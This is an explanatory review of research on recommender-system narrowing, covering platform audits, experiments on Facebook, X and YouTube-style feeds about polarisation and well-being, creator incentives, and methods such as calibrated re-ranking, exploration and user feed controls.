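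Each account spent a day searching for its assigned material and watching at least 25 matching videos. After a day's wait, it used the main feed for about an hour a day, usually for 15 days. It watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched its interests and skipped the rest after a second or two. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1, to identify matching videos from their descriptions and audio transcripts. In tests on videos the researchers had labelled, it identified the topic correctly 95% to 98% of the time and the side taken 90% to 100%.

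The first 32 accounts started with both cooking and a polarising topic. Videos on these topics soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of those videos were about cooking. After three days, the researchers had the accounts watch another 25 videos on the polarising topic, but this made little difference.

Another 32 accounts started with only a polarising topic, but they still liked any cooking video that appeared. The table shows how many videos on its topic each group of eight accounts received over the 15 days.

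| Starting topic | Videos on that topic |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Each politics account got about 43 political videos a day, while the climate accounts together got one every two or three days. Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds of the climate, vaccination and flat-earth accounts, but levelled off at about a quarter of the politics feeds.

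Pecher and colleagues describe the drift towards cooking as a neutralising effect. They argue that popularity can't fully explain it, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics have similar numbers of uses. TikTok also often blocked search results for climate queries, which makes deliberate limits on that topic plausible. But the script could have produced much of the drift. Kaplan and colleagues found that cooking videos are common even in the feeds of accounts that showed no interest in them, and Pecher and colleagues' accounts liked every one they saw. Once a feed was mostly cooking, the account was liking well over half of its videos, while Zhao and colleagues' two real viewers liked about one in fifteen. Control accounts that never liked cooking videos would help separate the script's effect from TikTok's.

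The drift was also a form of narrowing. An account that began with vaccination and ended with a feed mostly about cooking had moved away from a contested subject, but it still wasn't shown a wide range of topics.

Accounts that started on one side of US politics mostly kept seeing that side, with no drift in either direction. In January 2026 the researchers ran four more accounts for nine days and had them like videos from both sides equally. Videos critical of right-wing politics rose from roughly 85% to 90% of the political videos these accounts saw. Earlier audits around the 2024 election had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning content. The system may have changed, or people may have been posting different videos. Solarova and colleagues warn that audit results are often hard to reproduce and may not stay valid for long.

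### What people read on other sites

A test account's feed may also be influenced by its activity on other websites. Google collects data from the many websites that use its services, and its privacy policy allows it to use that data to personalise recommendations. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) tested whether reading news on other websites changes what YouTube recommends.

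The researchers used 100 automated browsers, none of them logged in to a Google account. Each first watched a sports video, because YouTube's homepage was otherwise empty. Four groups then visited news sites that ranged from the extreme left to the extreme right, a fifth visited articles that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation, and a control group visited no news. The browsers opened 20 articles and returned to YouTube's homepage each day for five days. The researchers ran the experiment in Chrome, which allowed tracking, and in Brave, which blocked it.

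To label the recommendations, the researchers turned each video's title and transcript into a vector and compared it with the vectors of known false claims. The average cosine similarity rose by 0.0134 in Chrome after the browsers had opened the articles, but it didn't rise in Brave.

The difference between the browsers suggests that tracking had some effect, but the result is preliminary. Chouaki and colleagues report no significance test or separate figures for the six groups, and haven't yet labelled the videos' politics. Similarity to a false claim is also a rough measure of misinformation, because a video that debunks a claim uses many of the same words. Ordinary news is probably more similar to these claims than sport is, so the figure could rise just because YouTube recommended more news.

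If the effect holds up, auditors will have to control what their accounts do elsewhere on the web. Two accounts with identical YouTube histories could get different feeds because one browser had been used to read the news. A researcher who looked only at YouTube would attribute the difference to chance.

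## How to judge the effects on users and society

An audit can show that a feed has narrowed, but not whether anyone is worse off. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, argue that narrow recommendations matter only if they change users' beliefs, feelings or preferences. That test is slightly too strict, since a person who never hears about a band they would have loved has lost something even if their opinions and mood stay the same. But it is a fair criticism of studies that only count topics.

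Each possible harm needs its own evidence. A narrow feed could change people's opinions or make them unhappy or bored, and a ranking system could change what creators produce. Narrowing can also be harmless. Somebody who uses one app only for cello lessons and gets the news elsewhere has an extremely narrow feed on that app, but probably isn't harmed by it.

A feed can do harm without narrowing what people see, and X may be an example. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere used a browser extension to collect the feeds of 715 American users, and asked them about their values. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *斯坦福大学研究*, reports that X's algorithm tended to recommend posts that conflicted with the user's own values. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, writes that the researchers suggest this happens because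 people reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm learns from those replies to recommend more of the same. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reports that Democrats were affected more. X's former head of product says the company has since cut such recommendations to roughly a tenth of their earlier level. The old feed could have scored well on a measure of political variety, because it showed people plenty of views they didn't share.

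### Does a like-minded feed change political opinions?

The largest direct test took place on Facebook during the 2020 US presidential election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured what American adults saw. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups on their own side of politics and 14.7% from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. The researchers classified sources by the estimated politics of the person or audience, not by what they posted, so a like-minded source could be someone who never posts about politics.

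The experiment had 23,377 participants and ran from 24 September to 23 December. For about half of them, Facebook ranked all content from like-minded sources lower. These sources then made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the freed space, rising from 25.6% to 35.9%, while sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. When treated users saw a like-minded post, they were more likely to engage with it than people in the control group.

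Nyhan and colleagues then compared the groups on eight measures of political attitudes, including belief in false claims, the extremity of people's views, and affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). They found no measurable effect on any of the eight, and could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A change of that size would move someone at the median past about 5% of other people.

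One reason for the result may be that only 6.9% of the median user's Facebook feed was political. At that rate, someone who sees 267 posts a day, the control group's average, sees about 18 political ones, roughly ten of them from like-minded sources. Reducing those ten by the same proportion as everything else would remove three or four posts a day, and would not change what the person gets from television, friends and other websites.

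Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, didn't try increasing it. They acknowledge that pushing people further into a bubble could have a larger effect than pulling them partly out.

Facebook's ranking was also unusual that autumn. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company made temporary emergency changes after the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. Their criticism concerns a companion study that compared Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one, where the changes would have affected only the ranked feed. Both groups in the like-minded experiment had ranked feeds, so the problem is probably less serious there, though the like-minded posts that Facebook removed for the experiment may have been tamer than usual.

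*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments that made recommendations more one-sided during a single sitting. The researchers built a copy of YouTube's interface and showed people a first video about either gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered four more. With the slanted system, three of the four took the same side as the video the person had just watched, compared with two with the balanced system. People watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes. The three experiments of this kind had 6,044 people in the final analysis.

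The slanted system was fairly easy to escape. It based each list on the latest video, so a single choice from the other side reversed the slant of the next list. Somebody who picked at random would choose the first video's side 75% of the time at the first choice but only 53% of the time at the fourth. The average over all four choices is about 62%, compared with 50% for the balanced system. The differences in people's actual choices were similar or smaller. Slanted recommendations raised the share of like-minded videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives.

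Participants' opinions hardly moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only detectable effects came from one of the two minimum-wage experiments. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving a single step on every five-point question. These effects did not appear in the other minimum-wage experiment, which had a different pool of participants.

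A fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, imitated a rabbit hole by playing a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference, but moderates moved modestly towards the side whose videos they were shown.

The results of these experiments can't be generalised to every subject. The researchers avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism because persuading participants of either would have been unethical. Many Americans also already have firm opinions about gun control.

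### When X's ranking changed people's views

An experiment on X found clearer effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either chronological or algorithmic, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They worked without X's cooperation. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately. The table shows the effect of each switch, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

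| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans emphasise | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a positive view of Ukraine's president | −7.4 | +0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them by 0.02. The second estimate comes from three times as many people, so a small sample can't explain why it is close to zero. Neither switch measurably changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

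According to Gauthier and colleagues, the asymmetry arose because people began to follow conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and those activists' posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. After the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who hadn't. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, which would also help to explain why turning off the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 had no detectable effect on attitudes.

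Another possible explanation is that people on the chronological feed react to an algorithm differently from other users. X sets the algorithmic feed as the default, so these people had deliberately chosen the chronological one. The result held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

This experiment tested which posts X promotes, not whether X creates filter bubbles. The algorithm gave people more posts from activists and entertainers and far fewer from news organisations, whose share of the feed fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Conservative posts made up a larger share of the political posts Democrats saw, at 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds compared with 5.4% in their chronological ones. In that respect, the algorithm widened what Democrats saw, although their views seem to have changed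 little. Republicans and independents appear to account for most of the shift in opinion.

The algorithmic feed was a little narrower by type of account. The study sorts accounts into five types, and the average shares give an effective number of 3.4 types for the algorithmic feed and 3.8 for the chronological one. But the political balance, the types of account and the popularity of the posts all changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the shift in opinion, if any, came from the narrowing. An experiment to find out would have to keep the balance of left and right the same and change only the number of topics or sources.

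Ranking can still affect polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X, in which researchers changed affective polarisation by moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. That experiment targeted hostility, whereas the Facebook experiment reduced all like-minded content, most of which was not about politics.

### Distress, satisfaction and boredom

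The fear about well-being is usually that a feed will show a vulnerable person little except harmful content, such as videos about extreme dieting. Stray and colleagues note that bots that watch unhealthy weight-loss videos tend to receive more of them. Tests with bots show what a platform recommends, but they can't measure how the videos affect viewers' health. Surveys of real viewers have the same selection problem as usage records, because people who are already unhappy with their bodies may seek these videos out.

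Experiments can avoid that problem. Stray and colleagues describe one in which Facebook changed the emotional tone of the posts in people's feeds, and this influenced the emotions those people expressed in their own posts. It is less certain that their feelings changed, because people may write less cheerfully out of tact when friends share bad news. A brief change in tone is also very different from months of videos about dieting or self-harm.

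The experiment on X measured life satisfaction more directly. Moving to the algorithmic feed raised dissatisfaction by 0.03 standard deviations and moving away from it raised dissatisfaction by 0.01, but neither effect is distinguishable from zero. The reported P values imply margins of error of about 0.07 and 0.04. These results are reassuring about the average user, but an average can hide serious harm to a few. If the algorithm lowered the well-being of 2% of users by a full standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by 0.02, which neither comparison could have detected. The participants were also adults on a platform known for politics, so the experiment provides little evidence about teenagers watching videos about weight.

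A better test would begin with the people who see the most of this content. Facebook's experiment on borderline nudity offers a model, but it measured likes and comments rather than wellbeing. A platform could lower the ranking of dieting videos for a random half of their heaviest viewers and ask both groups about their mood, eating and body image before the change, during it and several months later. Showing people fewer of these videos is also easier to justify ethically than showing them more.

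Even that experiment wouldn't show whether narrowness caused the harm, because showing fewer dieting videos reduces both harmful content and repetition, and either change might help. To separate the two, researchers could show everyone the same number of dieting videos, but in long runs for some people and mixed with videos on other subjects for the rest. If the long runs did more harm, variety would protect people even when the total stayed the same. If both groups fared equally badly, adding variety wouldn't help, and the platform would need to remove the videos.

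Boredom is a milder harm, but it probably affects more people, and the usual satisfaction measures are poorly suited to detecting it. Kuaishou's one-tap question is about a single video, so somebody could honestly answer "Satisfied" after each of twenty baking videos and then close the app because they were sick of baking.

Viewing time is also an ambiguous measure. In the YouTube-style experiments, slanted recommendations increased time on the site by 7.3 minutes for moderates who started with a liberal video and reduced it by 4.9 minutes for moderates who started with a conservative one, both large changes against an average of 23 minutes. The experiments covered different topics, but the researchers suspect that their "moderates" leaned slightly liberal, so a list of mostly conservative videos put them off. If so, whether a one-sided list increases or reduces viewing time depends on how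 well it matches the viewer's tastes.

Showing people a smaller share of posts from like-minded sources had no significant effect on the time they spent on Facebook, though they saw 255 posts a day instead of 267. This suggests that a platform can change the mix of sources substantially without losing users' attention. The result doesn't show whether users enjoyed the new mix more.

Boredom may partly explain why Spotify's least active subscribers were more likely to leave if their listening was narrow. But people who care little about music might play the same few songs and cancel their subscriptions without ever being bored by the recommendations. To find out, a platform should randomly vary the range of what it recommends and ask people about whole sessions or months as well as single videos.

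### What creators learn to make

All these experiments take the supply of posts and videos as given. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they therefore miss how ranking changes that supply. A ranking system gives some messages more attention, and people who post notice which ones spread and make more like them. Over time this changes what is available to everybody. On this view, an experiment may correctly find that a feed has little effect on its readers' beliefs even though the ranking system is seriously damaging public debate.

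The argument depends first on partisan attacks being rewarded with engagement, and the evidence for that is good. Petrova's *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, which found that partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. Some of that gap would exist without any ranking, because people react to a fight wherever they see one.

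To measure the effect of ranking, researchers have to separate the effect of a post's position in the feed from that of its appeal. In the X experiment, posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Promotion alone may not explain this gap, since the algorithm both picks popular posts and makes them more popular. Moehring's study of Reddit's politics community addresses this problem by using a discontinuity in the site's ranking code, a point where posts jump in rank for reasons unrelated to their appeal, to estimate how a post's position affects the number of comments it gets.

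Creators then respond to the reward. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on recommendation algorithms, American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Munger, a political scientist who models social media as a market with supply and demand, argues that the influence of audiences on producers is by far the largest effect of these platforms. Törnberg (2026), in *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, extends the argument to journalists and political movements, and says that studies of exposure "measured the wrong thing". In his account, politicians who aren't outrageous find it harder to be heard, even though nobody orders them to be outrageous.

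This is plausible, but politicians might also have become less civil because of television, closer elections or angrier voters. Newspapers also chased attention long before platforms ranked feeds by predicted clicks. To show that ranking in particular is to blame, researchers need evidence that creators change what they post when the ranking changes. They could randomly select some creators to get extra reach for calm, informative posts, then compare what those creators and a control group post over the next few months.

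The mix of content can change because some creators quit, even if no creator changes how they post. Suppose a hundred local politicians post online, half combative and half calm, and none of them ever changes style. Each year 20% of the calm ones quit because hardly anyone responds, compared with 10% of the combative ones. After five years, about 16 calm politicians and 30 combative ones remain, so the combative share has risen from 50% to 64%. A study that followed individual politicians would find no change in their behaviour, and would miss this effect unless it also counted those who had left.

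Platforms can alter these incentives by changing what they reward. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models a feedback loop between users' behaviour and the visibility of items. In that model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. As with the simulations of narrowing, the strength of the effect on a real platform is unknown.

Changes in supply also make narrowing harder to measure. Suppose short, dramatic recipes do so well on a video app that most cooks stop making anything else. Every viewer then sees a narrower range of recipes, including people who never look at a recommendation. Comparing each feed with the catalogue on the same date is usually good practice, but here it would show no narrowing because the catalogue has narrowed too. To detect this, researchers need to track the catalogue over several years.

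Recommender systems could also widen what people see. Personalised podcast recommendations at Spotify spread plays over more shows than a list of hits did. If that continued for years, it might make niche shows worth producing and give listeners a wider catalogue. We can't tell from Clementson's argument about misinformation whether the narrowing or the widening effect is stronger for topics, because a ranking system can reward angry posts on many different subjects.

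### Do short experiments miss the real effects?

A common objection to the null results is that three months, let alone 23 minutes, is too short. It combines several claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that small effects add up. Suppose each three months in a like-minded feed moves a person's attitudes by 0.01 standard deviations, too little for any of these experiments to detect. If every change is permanent, the total after ten years is 0.4, which is substantial. But if half of the accumulated change wears off every three months, the total never exceeds 0.02. The disagreement is largely about how long effects last. Nyhan and colleagues note that the effects of political information are often temporary, but the X experiment found one that can persist because people keep following the accounts they have added.

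Some evidence counts against a large build-up of effects over time. On Facebook, the effect of reducing like-minded content didn't vary detectably with how many years people had used the platform. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) used two large surveys that questioned the same Americans repeatedly, one about the 2020 election and one about Covid-19, together with records of their online activity. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not significantly associated with a decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study wasn't an experiment, and it measured how much people used the platforms, not how narrow their feeds were.

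Short studies can also detect effects, as a seven-week study on X did. The researchers who ran the YouTube-style experiments reviewed a decade of comparable studies in the journal that published theirs. The median participant spent only 101 seconds with the persuasive material, yet many of those studies reported strong effects. If one-sided recommendations had a powerful immediate influence, 23 minutes of exposure should have revealed it. A slow influence, or one confined to a small group of susceptible people, could still have gone unnoticed.

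A longer experiment would help measure slow effects, and researchers outside the platforms can now run one. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* describes a study that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. One version moved civil posts up. Studying new users would be even more informative than studying existing users for longer, because years of recommendations haven't yet influenced new users' habits or the accounts they follow.

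Running the same experiment for longer still doesn't measure society-wide effects. The blog post *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (squidgetx, 2023) describes a social media company that turned off ranking for a small portion of its users for a few weeks. Those users spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more stories. Squidgetx objects that creators and the company had spent years adapting to the ranking, so the experiment couldn't show what the platform would be like without it.

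For example, suppose that 20% of posts were hostile before a platform introduced ranking, and that creators have since raised this to 40%. The ranked feed now shows 50% hostile posts and a chronological feed shows 40%. An experiment that compares the two will find that ranking adds 10 percentage points, but the true increase since before ranking is 30 points. The experiment misses the other 20 points because the control group's feed has risen by that much too.

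People who leave a platform no longer see the content on it, including any that creators adapted to its ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. But they also lost their friends' posts, their groups and everything else on the site, so the result can't be attributed to ranking. They may still have encountered stories that their friends and newspapers picked up from Facebook.

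To measure how ranking affects what people post, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read one another, such as separate language groups or local forums. It could then compare what people in different communities posted, read and believed. This would work better for neighbourhood groups than for national politics, because a senator writes one post for everybody and would have little reason to change it for the few communities with a different ranking.

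## How to widen recommendations

A service that finds its recommendations are narrow has to identify the cause before it changes anything, because a fix for one cause can leave others in place. If it recommends ten romances to Nadia, the ranking rule may favor them, the system may have stopped testing whether she likes other genres, or it may be relying on two weeks of clicks that didn't reflect her tastes.

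| What has gone wrong | A sign of it | What may help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking leaves out smaller interests | Good action films sit just below the cut | Re-ranking | Some accuracy, extra computing |
| The system has stopped testing its guesses | It has almost never shown the user certain topics | Exploration | Weaker picks in the reserved places |
| The system has misread behaviour | The user keeps seeing a topic they say they don't want | User controls | The user's time and attention |

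### Re-ranking to restore known interests

Steck leaves the model alone and rebuilds the list afterwards. The re-ranking step looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × (sum of the films' relevance scores) − λ × C

where C is the calibration divergence and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much calibration counts.

Checking every possible list would take far too long, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten films from 100 candidates. Steck uses a greedy procedure instead. It starts with an empty list, tries each remaining candidate in the next place, keeps the one that gives the highest value, and repeats. Choosing the ten films this way takes 955 trials.

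Nadia's history is 70% romance and 30% action. As in the earlier example, when she picks a film from either genre, she has a 4.2% chance of choosing the top film and a 2.0% chance of choosing the tenth. Suppose the chances in between fall in equal steps. The best romance scores 0.7 × 4.2%, or 0.029, and the best action film scores 0.013. With λ at 0.5, both parts of the formula count equally, so the procedure can compare films by their score minus the divergence of the list each would produce.

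| Place | Value if a romance comes next | Value if an action film comes next | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.105 | −2.852 | Romance |
| 2 | −1.106 | −0.068 | Action |
| 3 | 0.025 | −0.262 | Romance |
| 4 | 0.020 | −0.069 | Romance |
| 5 | −0.003 | −0.009 | Romance |
| 6 | −0.030 | 0.009 | Action |

An action film takes second place because a list with no action films has a very high divergence. In fifth place, a second action film would give a divergence of 0.021, compared with 0.028 for a fourth romance, but the romance is chosen because its higher score outweighs that difference. The third action film takes ninth place, so the finished list has seven romances and three action films. The sum of the scores is 0.205, about 5% lower than the 0.217 for ten romances.

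Because the procedure fills the list from the top, someone who looks at only three films still sees two romances and an action film. The procedure doesn't always find the best list, but Steck shows that, for a closely related objective, it reaches at least 63% of the best possible value at every list length.

The right λ depends on the scale of the scores and the length of the list. Nadia's scores are small probabilities, so the divergence dominates. If the model instead gave star ratings from 1 to 5, the list would contain far more romances at the same λ. On MovieLens, a λ of 0.9 cut the average divergence of fifty-film lists by two-thirds, while the share of held-back films they contained fell only from 46.4% to 46.0%. In the top ten, the same λ reduced that share from 20.9% to 14.6%. Steck therefore suggests raising λ further down the list, so that the first few films stay almost the same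 and the smaller interests appear below them.

Re-ranking can only choose from the items the model passes to it. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found that researchers most often re-rank the model's top 100 items. If the top 100 for Omar are all baking videos, no value of λ will add a chess video. The system would have to search for chess videos separately, as designs with several vectors per user do.

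### Adding interests the user doesn't have yet

Calibration matches recommendations to the mix of genres in a user's history, so Nadia's target share for documentaries is zero because she has watched none. For someone who has watched only romances, a perfectly calibrated list of ten recommendations would be all romances.

Steck's extension changes the target by mixing in a little of every genre:

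new target = β × prior + (1 − β) × history

The prior is a distribution that gives every genre some weight, such as an equal share or the genre's average share across all users. If the catalogue has ten genres, the prior is uniform and β is 0.1, Nadia's target becomes 64% romance, 28% action and 1% for each of the other eight genres.

That still isn't enough to change her list. With Steck's 1% smoothing, the ten-film list with the lowest divergence still has seven romances and three action films, because one documentary would make up 10% of the list when the target is 1%. Raising β to 0.2 makes new genres 16% of the target, but they then fill three of the ten places in the lowest-divergence list, alongside five romances and two action films. The formula penalises a missing genre heavily, so once adding one new genre lowers the divergence, adding several lowers it further. A service that uses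 this method should measure the share of new genres in its lists and not assume that β sets it.

A diversification method instead penalises each candidate for its similarity to films already in the list, ignoring the user's proportions. This can bring in unfamiliar genres. Steck points out that in a catalogue with only romance and action, the most diverse list would be half romance and half action, which is too much action for Nadia. The right strength of penalty may also differ for each user. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) cites Ziegler and colleagues as evidence that people value recommendations more as variety increases, up to a point, and less after that.

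### What re-ranking costs, and whether people notice

Most of the evidence on calibration comes from old records, which were the only test data in 88% of the papers Corrêa da Silva and Jannach surveyed. The live test described earlier adjusted popularity, and clicks held steady. Its result depended on where the engineers drew the line between popular and unpopular items, and a badly placed line could have made the change too small to matter.

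The four user studies in the survey are mildly encouraging. In one, 32 people rated recipe suggestions based on what was in their shopping baskets. They liked diversified and calibrated suggestions significantly more than ones chosen purely for similarity, and rated the calibrated ones slightly above the diversified ones. In another, with 500 people, calibration steered viewers towards less popular, lower-budget films without making the recommendations seem worse. They noticed the change only when they were told about it. So a service could widen its lists without annoying people, but it shouldn't expect them to appreciate the change.

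Computing time varies widely between methods. Greedy procedures like Steck's are among the fastest. The slowest method in the survey's comparison treats the problem as a flow through a network, and the second slowest builds everyone's list together. A slow method may be impractical for a platform that builds a new list every time someone opens the app.

Averages can also conceal worse results for some users. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that calibration may make some people's lists less accurate or less varied, and that researchers rarely check for this. They add that a news recommender that matches past tastes could rank an important story lower because the reader has never followed the subject.

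### Exploration: testing what the system doesn't know

Re-ranking relies on the scores the system already has. If the system hasn't shown a user any chess videos for a year, its low score for chess may be out of date, and nothing in its data would reveal this. Exploration can correct such scores by recommending some items whose appeal to the user is uncertain and learning from the response.

Suppose the system has shown Lena 1,000 baking videos, of which she clicked 300, and four chess videos, of which she clicked one. Its best guesses are 30% for baking and 25% for chess, so a ranking by best guess always puts baking first. A common alternative adds a margin for uncertainty. If p is the observed click rate and n is the number of showings, the margin might be one standard error:

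√(p(1 − p)/n)

This raises baking to 31% and chess to 47%, so chess gets the next place. If Lena then clicks 20 of 100 chess videos, her rate is 20% and the margin shrinks to 4 points, so chess drops behind baking again, this time based on evidence. If she clicks 35 instead, her click rate alone is enough to put chess ahead.

Learning from how users respond to the inserted videos matters as much as reserving a place for them. A system that inserts random videos without using these responses adds variety only while it keeps inserting them, and it can't identify new interests.

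Exploration can be slow. Suppose a feed shows ten videos a day and reserves one place for testing 50 unfamiliar topics in turn. If a user would click 5% of the videos on a topic, the system needs to show about 14 of them for an even chance of at least one click. Testing all 50 topics this way would take about 700 days. A short-video app that shows 300 videos a day and reserves a tenth of them would need about three weeks. Services that show few items can save time by exploring topics that similar users enjoy, but they will then miss the user's more surprising interests.

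Exploration also gives users weaker recommendations now for a benefit that arrives months later, if at all. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2024) reports live experiments on a very large short-video platform. It notes that ordinary tests often find that exploration has a neutral or even negative effect on engagement, partly because both groups share one catalogue, so the control group also benefits when exploration discovers a good video. The experiments split the catalogue as well as the users, and the paper links the larger pool of discovered videos to a better long-term user experience. This is a good commercial reason to explore, but it concerns the range of videos that find an audience. A platform could widen that range while each viewer's feed stayed on one topic.

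### Do corrections last?

A correction might work on the first day and then fade as the system retrains. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach simulated 50 rounds of recommendation to test this. In each round, every user received 30 items, picked one at random and rated it, usually close to four out of five. The researchers retrained the system after each round. They tested two re-ranking methods designed to give less popular items more exposure. One was a version of Steck's calibration that used popularity instead of genre.

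On a MovieLens dataset with about 96 ratings per user, both methods reduced the bias towards popular films throughout the simulation, but the effect was noticeable only when the correction's weight was high (0.6 or 0.8). On Epinions, a product-review dataset with far fewer ratings relative to its size, the methods often had little effect even at those weights. A service with sparse data therefore can't assume that re-ranking will limit a feedback loop.

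The researchers applied the correction in every round, so the effect is "lasting" only in the sense that re-ranking can keep working while it stays on. The simulation didn't test what happens after a platform switches it off. Simulated users choose at random, which probably also helps the correction. They are as likely to pick an unfamiliar film as a familiar one, so the films that re-ranking adds soon enter the training data. Someone who scrolls past every unfamiliar film would cause the system to score those films even lower. Both methods dealt with popularity, so the result is only indirect evidence about topics.

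### Correcting misread behaviour

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, gives the example of a person who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring and the person loses interest, but the feed may keep recommending articles about the illness. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) points out that a person may finish a video from enjoyment, from fear or to check whether it is true, and that viewing time alone can't separate these. Calibration would make the problem worse by recommending the illness in proportion to its share of the person's history, and exploration would take a while to outweigh that history. With the right button, the user could correct the mistake in a few seconds.

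Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in 2022 and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested" (Meta, *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*, 2022). According to Meta, people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of that kind of thing, which a system trained only on likes would get wrong. Using test accounts on TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues found that choosing "Not Interested" reduced a topic much more than skipping videos did.

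However, a button attached to one post is ambiguous. Someone who rejects a video of a burning house may be tired of disasters, that channel, or videos filmed by bystanders. Trattner wants controls to separate the source, the subject and the style, so that a person can keep following a local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos.

A reset is more drastic. Instagram lets people clear their learned recommendations, then learns again from what they do next. The accounts they follow stay in place unless they choose to remove them. A reset suits someone whose whole profile is wrong, but it won't stop a feedback loop that amplifies small leads, because the same rule will act on the new history. It also won't remove the influence of accounts that someone followed because of earlier recommendations, which is how X's algorithm kept affecting people's feeds after Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

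Platforms now also let people state their interests in words. Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for its Reels videos in December 2025 and extended it to other parts of the app in June 2026 (Сизов, 2026, *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом*). Facebook followed in October 2026. Users can describe what they want, and Facebook may ask follow-up questions about what they liked or disliked. They can also edit a list of interests inferred from their activity. Seeing the list may itself be useful, since people can't correct mistaken inferences they don't know about.

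Researchers at Princeton and EPFL, a Swiss university, go further and let users build the whole feed. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes their tool for the social network Bluesky. A user says broadly what the feed is for, chooses where its posts come from, edits written rules about what to include and exclude, and sets ranking priorities, and can revise any of these later. By April 2026, Princeton researchers were studying what happens when people control their feeds this way (Princeton Engineering, *What happens when social media users take back control?*, 2026). A tool like this makes the selection deliberate, but it doesn't guarantee variety, because a user can ask for posts on a single subject.

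### When an instruction conflicts with later clicks

Most of these controls add the user's request to the signals the system already uses. Trattner reports that Facebook combines written instructions with existing signals, and that TikTok's topic controls don't remove a subject completely. Some effects are also temporary. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that a request addressed to the algorithm in a public Threads post lasts three days. Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026) reports that Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period.

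After Omar watches three baking videos and one chess video, his best baking candidate scores 1.5 and his best chess candidate 0.6. If he asks for more chess and the system adds 1.0 to every chess video for a week, chess leads by 1.6 to 1.5. If he then watches two more chess videos that week, the chess score without the bonus rises to 1.8, and chess stays ahead after the bonus ends. If he watches nothing, chess falls back to 0.6 and his request has no lasting effect. A temporary boost therefore works like exploration, because it shows the user more of a topic he has asked for and lets the system learn whether he clicks on it.

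Asking for less of a topic is harder. Suppose Omar says he wants less baking and the system subtracts 1.0 from its score, which puts baking at 0.5, just below chess. If he then watches one baking video that a friend sends him, the score rises to 2.0 before the subtraction and 1.0 after it. Baking is back on top, even though Omar never withdrew his request.

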